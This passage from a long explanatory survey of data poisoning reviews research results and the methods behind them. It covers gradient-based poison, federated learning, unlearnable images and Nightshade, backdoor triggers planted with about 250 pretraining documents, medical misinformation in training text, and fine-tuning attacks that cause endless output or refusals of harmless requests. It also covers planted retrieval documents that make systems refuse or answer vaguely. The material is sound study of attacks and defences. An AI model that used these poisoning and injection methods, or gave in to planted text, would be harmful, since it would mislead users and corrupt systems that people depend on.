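$$(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,p=-\lambda g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=-\frac{1-\alpha+\lambda}{\alpha}\,g$$

where $\lambda$ is any positive number. At $\alpha=1\%$, the gradient of the poison has to be more than 99 times as strong as $g$. An attacker who can submit gradients directly just submits that one. An attacker who can submit only images needs an image that produces such a gradient, and there may not be one.

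Bouaziz and colleagues looked for images whose gradients come as close as possible to the desired one. They borrowed the method from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's private photograph from the gradient it produced. The computer starts with some image, compares its gradient with the desired one, adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer, and repeats. At 1% poison, images made to reverse training slowed it slightly at most, which fits the arithmetic above.

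A subtler target gradient worked better. It is the average clean gradient with every component shifted by a chosen number of standard deviations, so it stays fairly close to the gradients that clean examples produce. Images made to imitate it derailed training in three of four runs on CIFAR-10.

The experiment differs from that of Lu and colleagues in several ways at once:

| | Lu and colleagues, 2022 | Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025 |
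|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Training data, model type, training procedure | Parameters at every step, training procedure, and a dataset similar to the training data |
| Timing of the poison | Once, before training | New poison in every batch |
| Form of the poison | Altered real images with correct labels | Any image with valid pixel values, any label |
| Poison rate | 3% of the clean data | 1% of each full batch |
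| Worst result on CIFAR-10 | 94.95% to 89.41% (ResNet-18) | Random guessing, about 10% (small network) |

The result also depended on the training method. The attack worked against plain stochastic gradient descent, in which the size of each step follows the size of the gradient, but it failed to break the small network when training used Adam, a popular method that rescales its steps. With 20% poison, that network's best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, and it took 17 to 34 passes through the data to get there instead of 4. The attack could break a small vision transformer (a newer kind of image network) trained with Adam, but only at higher poison rates. Requiring the poison to resemble real images also weakened the attack. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions "an impractical threat model for now".

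The two results are compatible because poison can do severe damage when the attacker follows the training and responds to every step, but has done only moderate damage when left on the web for a developer to collect. A developer would notice a collapse to 10% before release, though, so the attack would mainly waste time and computing power. An attack that only slows training down could also waste a lot of both.

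### Federated learning on millions of devices

Outsiders do see the parameters repeatedly in one common kind of training, federated learning. Many devices train a model together without handing over their data, as when phone keyboards learn to predict the next word. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of devices, each device trains it briefly on its own data, and the server averages the changes the devices send back.

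A hijacked device can poison its own data or send a false change directly. If the server averages the changes it receives, one device can ruin the model by sending a huge change. Bouaziz and colleagues credit this result to Blanchard and colleagues (2017).

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) examined how serious the danger is for systems in commercial use. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Google, concluded that federated learning withstands indiscriminate poisoning well under realistic conditions, even with simple defences that need little computation.

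Scale matters a lot because an attacker who controls a small share of the phones rarely gets one into a round. Suppose a million phones take part, an attacker has hijacked 1,000 of them, and the server picks 100 at random in each round. About nine rounds in ten will include no hijacked phone. When a round does include one, the server can shrink any unusually large change to a fixed maximum, so that the phone has about as much influence as any of the other 99. Later rounds without hijacked phones then tend to undo the damage.

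Laboratory attacks often assume a far stronger attacker. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes the attacker has fake devices equal to 20% of the genuine ones. With a million genuine phones, the attacker would have 200,000 fakes, and an average round of 100 devices would include about 17 of them. This is possible if the service doesn't check who is joining, because one computer can then pose as many devices. A federated system's safety may therefore depend more on how it admits devices than on how it averages their changes.

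Poisoning the data on a device is even weaker than poisoning the change the device sends. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, Shejwalkar and colleagues thought that data poisoning could do only limited harm and that designing the poison with gradients would take too much computing. Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment challenges the claim that the harm is limited, but it used a small network and gave the attacker a guaranteed share of every batch.

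### Data that owners make unlearnable

A photographer might make pictures unlearnable before posting them, so that people can still enjoy the pictures but can't usefully train a model on them.

One well-known method, by Huang and colleagues (2021), does the opposite of what one might expect. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the owner looks for changes $\delta$ to the images $D$ that make them easier to learn:

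$$\min_\theta\;\min_\delta\; L(D+\delta,\theta)$$

The idea is to give the network a shortcut. Suppose the owner adds one faint pattern to every dog picture and a different one to every cat picture. A network can then sort the training images by the patterns alone, without learning anything about dogs or cats. Its training loss falls almost to zero, so training seems to have gone very well, but the network fails on new photographs because they lack the patterns. Zhe and Sakuma cite a method by Yu and colleagues (2022) that builds on this explanation, using patterns so simple that even a linear classifier can tell them apart.

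The shortcut works only if nearly all the training images contain it. Lu and colleagues used Huang's method to alter different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on each version. Accuracy was still 86.85% when 80% of the images were altered, but fell to 19.93% when all of them were.

The shortcut explanation accounts for this sudden drop. If a fifth of the images are clean, the patterns don't help the network classify them, so it can reduce its loss on those images only by learning what the animals look like. What it learns also works on new photographs, so the altered images do little harm. A developer can therefore avoid most of the damage by adding clean pictures from another source.

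Zhe and Sakuma tried to design changes that survive this mixing. They first train a deliberately bad model, using clean images together with the owner's images under random wrong labels. They then adjust the owner's images, with their correct labels, so that a model trained on the mixture moves towards the bad model's parameters at every step. The owner doesn't need to know which clean images the developer will add, only to have similar ones. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as a percentage:

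| Share of training images altered | Huang's method, tested by Lu and colleagues | Zhe and Sakuma's method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4 | 88.4 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 72.0 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 64.1 |
| 80% | 86.9 | 60.2 |
| 100% | 19.9 | 19.4 |

The improvement requires larger changes to the images. Zhe and Sakuma let each pixel value change by up to 25 on a scale of 255, about a tenth of the full range. With a limit of 8, accuracy was still 90.9% when 80% of the images were altered. Larger changes don't fully explain the improvement, however, because most of the seven earlier methods they tested had the same limit of 25, and none of the seven brought accuracy below 86% with 80% of the images altered.

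### Countermeasures against unlearnable data

Zhe and Sakuma also tested defenses against their method. Several standard ways of varying images during training, such as blending pairs of pictures, made little difference when 40% to 80% of the images were altered. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with deliberately harmful noise, helped most when every image was altered. It raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.9%, still less than half the clean level. Removing the most obviously predictive features should in principle remove shortcuts, but it made accuracy worse. With 40% of the images altered, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 72.0% without any defense.

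A developer who collects images from several sources can look for an altered source by training a separate model on each one and testing all the models on clean images. The model trained on the protected source does very badly. This countermeasure found the altered source in every trial, but it requires extra training. If the developer then discards the protected images, the owner has still succeeded in keeping them from being used.

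Simpler treatments may defeat other methods. Zhe and Sakuma cite work by Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) that counters this kind of protection by compressing the images, which tends to remove faint patterns. Changing how the model is built can also help. In 2024, Lu and colleagues found that Huang's method was much less effective against a classifier on top of a fixed feature extractor, probably because the extractor has already learned which features to detect and can't add the owner's patterns to them.

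A more basic objection is that owners can't change a picture's protection after publishing it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2022), writing about facial recognition, argued that such protection gives "a false sense of security", because a company can keep a copy of the picture and wait for a training method that the protection doesn't affect.

### Nightshade and image generators

Artists who want to protect their pictures from image generators also control only a tiny share of the training data. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, gets around this by attacking one subject at a time. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024), who describe the tool in *Nightshade*, observed that a generator may train on an enormous number of captioned pictures, but only a small part of them shows any particular thing. To corrupt how a generator draws dogs, the poison has to compete only with the pictures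 of dogs. SpamBayes had the same weakness, as 101 messages were enough to change the score of "scaffolding" because so few legitimate messages contained the word.

A picture poisoned with Nightshade might look to a person like a dog and have a caption about a dog, but faint changes to its pixels make an image generator process it as something else, such as a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator draws cats, or something in between, when a user asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, draws one subject. The damage also spread to related subjects, and poisoning many subjects at once could leave the model unable to produce any meaningful images.

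This meets the formal definition of targeted poisoning because it affects chosen requests, but those requests are ordinary ones. A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the failure immediately, unlike the user of a classifier whose accuracy has fallen by five points. Shan and colleagues present the tool as a last defence for artists against companies that ignore requests not to collect their work. They want to make unlicensed pictures risky to train on, and any loss of users' trust in the generator would be a side effect.

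The protection has met the same kind of counterattack as unlearnable data. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented LightShed, which uses a neural network to recognise the changes Nightshade makes to a picture and subtract them. In their tests, it detected nearly all the protected images. A company could use LightShed to discard those images, as the artists want, but it could also clean them and train on them anyway.

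## Experiments on language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, learn from text that almost anyone can add to. Developers first pretrain a model, training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly collected from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests.

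Pretraining text is the training data that outsiders can reach most easily. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could put malicious edits in at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing them to be included in the copies that developers download. That would be about 0.27% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model.

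### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning at the time, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the largest models, this came to 260 billion tokens. They trained the other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

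The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity is low for coherent prose and very high for random tokens, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

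The number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. At 0.1%, the rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length.

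The 250 documents made the models write gibberish only after the trigger. Without it the models wrote normally, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin a language model in general. Souly and colleagues designed the attack that way because they assumed the attacker wants to keep the backdoor hidden. In a related experiment, they taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

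### Why a trigger takes so little poison

Suppose an attacker puts a made-up word in 250 poisoned documents, always followed by gibberish, and the word appears nowhere else. Every occurrence then trains the model to produce gibberish after the word, and no clean document counteracts that training. If the attacker instead uses a common word that also appears in a million clean documents, gibberish follows only 250 of 1,000,250 occurrences, or 0.025%, so the model predicts better by continuing normally. Doubling the clean data would roughly halve that percentage, but gibberish would still follow the made-up word every time.

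Language models do more than count words, but like SpamBayes, they are harder to mislead where they have more clean evidence. SpamBayes was easier to mislead about the rare word "scaffolding" than about the common word "meeting". Nearly every clean document supports a language model's grammar, and a great many support its knowledge of history or arithmetic, so an attacker who wants to damage these general abilities has to outweigh all that evidence. By Kearns and Li's formula, applied loosely, a poison rate of 0.00016% can force the best possible learner into only about one extra mistake in 600,000.

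The trigger also makes the two behaviours easy to learn separately. The model can predict the poisoned documents well by learning that random tokens follow the trigger, which doesn't require it to change how it handles any other text.

Souly and colleagues suggest that 100 documents were too few because a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text. In the Pythia experiments, the model had to be trained on more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them. This fits the explanation, but they leave it as a hypothesis. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may help offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

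Zhang and colleagues mention that ordinary users might come across such a trigger if, for example, website owners put it on their pages. A chatbot that fetched one of those pages would then answer with nonsense.

### What survives later training

Most people use a language model only after its developer has fine-tuned it, which might remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers. They tried four attacks:

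| Aim of the poison | Trigger | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the user's private instructions | Yes | Persisted, and above 1 billion parameters revealed more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a chosen product or state a chosen falsehood | No | Answers shifted towards the attacker's choice |

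The researchers repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

The attack on safety training failed to make the models give more harmful answers, but they often became incoherent when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour. An attacker who only wanted the models to break down would still have partly succeeded.

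It is still unclear how long such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning, though they tested this only on smaller models. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Later work has still focused on triggers. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of open English-French models whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers in the pretraining data so that researchers could study them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent carry out a harmful action even after the developer has trained it for its job.

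### False claims without a trigger

The last attack in the table affects anyone who asks about the chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues wrote poisoned conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, always favouring the same side of each pair. One of the resulting models told a user that California was larger than Texas.

Alber and colleagues tried something similar with medicine in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They started with the Pile, a public collection of training text, and picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile mention these topics. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing misinformation, and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields.

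Models trained on the altered collection gave more false answers on the topics under attack and more harmful answers on other medical subjects. The researchers then lowered the share of misinformation in the training data step by step. At 0.001%, over 7% of answers still contained false information. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Clean models also make mistakes, so the poison accounts for only part of the 7%, but TechSpot does not give the clean models' error rate.

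The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that the poison was concentrated on a few subjects. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in less than 0.1% of the Pile. Misinformation equal to 0.001% of the Pile could then make up more than 1% of the material on a single topic, while a benchmark covering all of medicine might have hardly any questions on that topic. This concentration doesn't explain why the benchmarks also didn't detect the harm on other medical subjects.

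The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 false articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. The estimate assumes that the number of false articles needed grows in proportion to the training data. This seems reasonable for medical topics, because a larger dataset also contains more accurate articles that contradict the false ones.

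Patients often can't tell that medical advice is wrong, so the false answers might hurt people for a long time without making anyone doubt the model.

A 2026 study casts some doubt on how well false claims survive fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model found a sentence favouring the chosen company more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model did so about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added:

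| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, a poisoning rate of 0.001% affected the largest model almost four times as strongly as the smallest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens, because larger models were given more text. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect in the largest model. In Alber and colleagues' study, by contrast, fine-tuning the models to follow instructions did not repair the damage. The two studies measured different things, and a slight preference for one company over another may be easier to remove than detailed medical falsehoods.

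Graf and colleagues also used saved web pages to simulate an attacker posting poison in website comments, and estimated how much would get into the training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments remained when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

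Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Poison meant to make a model produce gibberish may therefore be less likely to reach training than poison that reads like an ordinary opinion.

### General damage at realistic rates

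Very few experiments have measured the general damage from poisoning without a trigger at rates an outsider could plausibly reach. The closest is a study of perplexity on clean text by Halder and colleagues, who used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies because they were looking for overall damage. If their results extended to very low rates and damage fell in proportion to the poison rate, the damage at 0.00016%, the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest models, would be about 6,000 times smaller than at 1%.

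The Poison Fountain campaign encourages website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' data collectors. The 250-document result doesn't imply that such a campaign could make a model worse at everything, because that result depends on a trigger whose effect clean text never counteracts.

Heavy exposure to poisoned text can make a model incoherent. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training models that could already hold a conversation on text containing false facts. At first the models defended the false facts fluently. With more training, usually after about 1,000 steps, they began to repeat themselves and lose coherence, though they still asserted the false facts. The researchers' explanation is that the poisoned text had overwritten what the models had learned about conversation. A commercial product would break down this way only if its developer kept training on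 such data for a long time and ignored increasingly strange output.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are so much smaller than pretraining sets that a single example can affect how a model behaves. A model ends an answer by producing a "stop" marker, and it learns roughly how long answers should be from the fine-tuning examples. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked seven models for extremely long answers and got fewer than 2,000 tokens on average.

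They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on ten examples, nine of them ordinary and one with a repetitive answer as long as the model could produce. Afterwards, when someone asked it to repeat a word or phrase, the model went on until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. A copy trained on ten ordinary examples stopped after about 490. The attack cost less than a dollar. Examples built on long articles or code did not produce such long answers, probably because they lack a simple pattern that the model can continue.

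Ordinary answers stayed the same length, and their average quality score was 9.4 out of 10 with or without the poison, so most users would notice nothing. The attacker or an accomplice would have to send the requests that trigger the long answers, hoping to waste computing power and slow the service for everyone else.

Someone who publishes a complete model has more control and can make a trigger set off endless output by leaving the stop marker out of the poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues also used triggers to make AI agents repeat the same action in a loop. This might discourage users more than a slow chatbot would, because the agent visibly fails to finish its job.

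Far less research has gone into making models refuse harmless requests. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack and another that made models mention a chosen brand. A model that kept refusing reasonable questions would annoy many more people than one that breaks only when asked to repeat a word. But users might not suspect sabotage, because ordinary safety training can have the same effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model, to refuse harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones, whether or not the data contained poison.

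Poison can also steer a model's answers on particular tasks without much effect on anything else. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open models with 1% poison in their fine-tuning data. In the most favourable setting for the attacker, 11 of the 12 gave the attacker's answer more than 70% of the time on the chosen tasks. The same behaviour appeared in less than 0.5% of answers on other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. The poison rate was thousands of times higher than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but this narrowly targeted poison did little general damage.

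### Faulty code

Public code already contains many mistakes, so studies of coding models give some idea of how much bad data these models can tolerate. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) used a program that checks code without running it and found quality problems in about 5% of the functions in open-source datasets. A model fine-tuned on all the code and another fine-tuned without the flawed functions performed about equally well at generating code.

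Models can still learn individual bugs. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared how often coding models reproduced a known bug with how often they reproduced the corrected code. The models had seen fewer bugs than corrections in training, yet they reproduced the bugs more often. The tendency was particularly strong when the training data contained only the faulty version, so nothing contradicted the mistake, as with the made-up trigger word. But seeing only the corrected version made the models only slightly more likely to produce it, so the balance of examples can't be the whole explanation.

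These studies examined accidental mistakes, and an attacker could choose worse ones. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 12 recurring links between flaws in training data and flaws in generated code. It says the field still needs controlled attribution, meaning experiments that isolate the effect of one kind of flaw. Coding assistants are a more promising target for an attack on trust than medical chatbots, because a programmer whose software crashes will quickly notice that the generated code is wrong, although a subtle security hole might go unnoticed for years.

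### Poisoning models that copy other models

AI companies sometimes have reason to poison other developers' training data. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch, especially if the teacher writes out its reasoning. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) designed a way for the teacher's owner to alter that reasoning so that it remains useful to customers but makes a student trained on it worse (*Antidistillation Sampling*).

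A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The owner wants to favour tokens that are harmful to train on. In principle, the owner could do this by measuring, for every token $x$ in the vocabulary, how much one training step on $x$ would raise a student's loss on some task, such as solving mathematical problems. The owner doesn't know which student a competitor will use, so they use a different small model, with parameters $\theta_P$, as a substitute.

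Tens of thousands of training steps for each word would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. Let $g$ be the gradient of the stand-in's loss on the task, the direction in which its parameters would have to move to make it worse. For a very small training step, the increase in loss is proportional to the inner product of $g$ with the gradient of $\log p(x;\theta_P)$, where $p$ is the probability that the stand-in gives to $x$. That inner product also tells how fast $\log p(x;\theta_P)$ changes when the parameters move along $g$. So the owner can make a slightly worse copy of the stand-in, with parameters $\theta_P+hg$ for some tiny $h$, and calculate

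$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+hg)-\log p(x;\theta_P)}{h}$$

A token that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does is a harmful one to learn from. Running the two versions once each gives $d(x)$ for the whole vocabulary. At the standard setting for randomness, the teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

$$p_T(x)\,e^{\lambda d(x)}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose the teacher would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that $\lambda d(x)$ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are about 48% and 52%. The less likely token is now slightly ahead, but both remain plausible. A token that the teacher considers absurd stays unlikely unless $\lambda$ is large.

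Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematical problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the stand-in. When the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly, training on its reasoning made the student less accurate than it had been before distillation. Making the teacher's output more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

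The protection also means that the owner's customers get more wrong answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy fell by roughly 40% while the teacher's fell by 20%. Few companies could make their product that much worse without customers noticing, so a company that used the method could lose some of their trust.

The damage to the student may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the protection breaks easily when the student continues with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns a reward for correct answers. The rewards depend on the answers to the problems and not on the teacher's text, so the teacher's owner can't poison them.

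## Experiments on systems that answer from retrieved documents

A document planted in a retrieval system's collection can change an answer as soon as the system has indexed it, without going through the filters, rewriting and fine-tuning that poisoned training text has to survive before it affects users. It also needs no secret trigger, because an ordinary question is enough to retrieve it.

### What a planted document has to do

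A typical retrieval system turns every document into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question and picks the few documents whose numbers are closest (five in most experiments). A planted document has to rank among those five. It then has to change what the model writes, even though the other four may contain the correct answer. The chance of success is therefore a product:

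$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{fetched})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{fetched})$$

Getting a planted document retrieved is fairly easy in the laboratory, since a document that closely resembles a question will rank high for it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) report in *Machine Against the RAG* that over 97% of their planted documents reached the top five results for the question they targeted, and that none came up for any other question.

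How hard it is to change the answer depends on the attacker's aim. A steering attack has to make the model choose a particular false answer over the true one. PoisonedRAG, a well-known example, plants five documents for each question, enough to fill the whole set that the model reads. A blocking document only has to stop the model from settling on any answer, so it doesn't need to make a falsehood convincing. It can also exploit the model's training to decline when it has too little information or a subject looks dangerous.

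That suggests blocking should take less effort than steering, but steering isn't very hard either. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven steering attacks. The best one produced the attacker's answer 87% of the time when no other attack was competing with it.

A steered answer looks like any other answer, while a user who gets a refusal knows at once that the system has failed, though not why. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless consider blocking the stealthier attack, because language models often decline to answer and nobody can fact-check a refusal. They imagine attackers who want to hide something, such as a restaurant's bad reviews or complaints about an employee, and who succeed if users accept the refusal and move on. An attacker who wants people to give up on the system would have to make it refuse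 them repeatedly.

### Blocking by trial and error

Shafran and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of two standard collections. Natural Questions has about 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million web documents gathered by Bing. The researchers planted one document per question.

The attacker doesn't know which model the system uses but can question the system and edit the planted document repeatedly. The attacker starts with meaningless filler, swaps words at random, and keeps any swap that brings the system's reply closer in meaning to a refusal. A question counted as blocked if the system answered it before the attack, rightly or wrongly, but not afterwards. Between 28% and 73% of questions were blocked, depending on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal the attacker was aiming for.

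Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each reply answered the question, because refusals vary too much for simpler measures. For example, when asked how many seasons the series *Goliath* had, one model wrote a long, apologetic paragraph about the show without giving a number. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning rated this reply much closer to the normal answer (0.78) than to a plain refusal (0.34).

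The documents worked poorly on systems other than the one they were made for. When tried on another of the six models, they blocked at most 19% of questions, and on eight larger models, most of them commercial, they blocked between 0% and 13%. Rewording the question cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%. The search still fetched the document for roughly two thirds of the reworded questions, so most of the loss came from the document's weaker effect on the model. The random swaps had apparently tuned the document to one exact wording. They also made it look like gibberish, which a filter could easily catch.

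### Setting off safety refusals

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler attack in *Hoist with His Own Petard*. They planted text containing a dangerous request that any safety-trained model should refuse, worded so that the model would respond to that request instead of the user's question. The attack requires no trial and error on the target system, and the same text can block every question for which the system retrieves it.

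Suo and colleagues tested eight models on thousands of questions from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, a Wikipedia collection whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. With one planted document per question, the models refused to answer between 25% and 97% of questions. GPT-4 refused 79% on HotpotQA but only about 25% on the other two collections.

An attacker who knew the search model could also group similar questions and plant one document per group. On HotpotQA, 785 documents (0.015% of the collection) were enough to target 4,232 questions, and GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92% of them. This experiment came closer to a general breakdown than any other blocking experiment, but the attacker had the full list of questions in advance.

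The clean system failed to answer 43% of the original HotpotQA questions and 13% of those in the other two collections. Suo and colleagues excluded these questions, which is correct for measuring the effect of an attack. A real user would have encountered both these failures and those caused by the attack, with no way to tell them apart.

The attack works less well on newer models. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused at most 6% of questions, while the older Llama-3-8B refused between 68% and 75%. The planted text relied on the model confusing commands inside a document with the user's request, and developers now train models to distinguish the two.

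### Documents that block unfamiliar models

Li and colleagues designed an attack that uses no commands. Its documents look like ordinary records but make an innocent question seem risky to answer, so the model applies its own standards and refuses. For instance, if a user asks who someone is, an invented court order might appear to forbid disclosing the name.

The attacker builds a small imitation of the target system with a language model they can use freely, and never queries the target itself. They have another model write documents until one ranks high and makes the imitation refuse to answer, then plant that document in the real system. This works only if different models refuse for similar reasons. Li and colleagues believe they do, because developers train them to avoid similar risks, and call this "alignment homogeneity".

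They tested nine models on 200 questions from each of the three collections, again with one document per question. The models refused 46% to 94.5% of the questions they had answered before. The attack needed an average of nine language model calls per document, compared with 3,913 when Li and colleagues repeated the trial-and-error attack.

The table shows the results of the three attacks against GPT-5.2. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of planted documents that the search fetched, and the second is the percentage of questions the model refused.

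| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (Shafran and colleagues) | 96 / 22 | 90 / 20 | 98 / 25 |
| Dangerous request (Suo and colleagues) | 94 / 6 | 82 / 2 | 100 / 5 |
| Invented risk (Li and colleagues) | 82 / 76 | 71 / 69 | 100 / 95 |

The search fetched the older attacks' documents more often on the first two collections, but those documents usually had no effect on GPT-5.2's answers. On Natural Questions, the invented records led to a refusal in about 93% of the cases where the search fetched them (76.3 divided by 82.4).

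On HotpotQA, a rival attack that combined a safety warning with an explicit command to refuse did better than the invented records against eight of the nine models. A filter that looks for commands cut the rival attack's success rate to 7% or less, but the invented records still worked on more than half of the questions.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models share grounds for refusal by checking whether the models refused the same questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average for pairs of models was 0.25. When the researchers shuffled each model's refusals among the questions, the value almost always stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

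The refusals of other companies' models also partly predicted which questions a model would refuse. In about 80% of pairs made up of one question a model refused and one it answered, more of the other models had refused the first question.

This agreement is consistent with shared standards, but also with other explanations. The collection may hold weak evidence on some questions, so that any objection is enough to change a model's response. Some planted documents may be more convincing than others. Li and colleagues showed that the wording of a question and its document couldn't explain the agreement, but that doesn't rule out either possibility. A kappa of 0.25 also means the models still disagreed a good deal.

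### Soft failures

A model can also fail without refusing. In a soft failure, it gives a fluent response that is too hedged or vague to be useful. For example, if a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the model might discuss the song at length and mention conflicting accounts without answering the question.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, measured such failures with an answer-utility score. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer on whether it resolved the question, how specific its facts were, and how much of it was padding.

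| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Accurate, specific and concise |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question, a little wordy |
| 3.6–3.9 | Relevant background, but important details missing |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and on topic, but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Open refusal, or a statement that information is lacking |

The attack uses the score to breed documents. A language model writes several candidates, the system answers the question with each one in its collection, and the candidates whose answers score closest to 3 become the basis for the next round. For an answer with score $u$, the distance from the target is

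$$\mathcal{D}(u)=|u-3|\times\begin{cases}1.5 & \text{if } u>3.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A useful answer that scores 4.2 therefore counts as 1.8 away from the target, while a refusal that scores 1.8 counts as only 1.2 away. If the attack can't get a vague answer, it selects for a refusal over a helpful reply.

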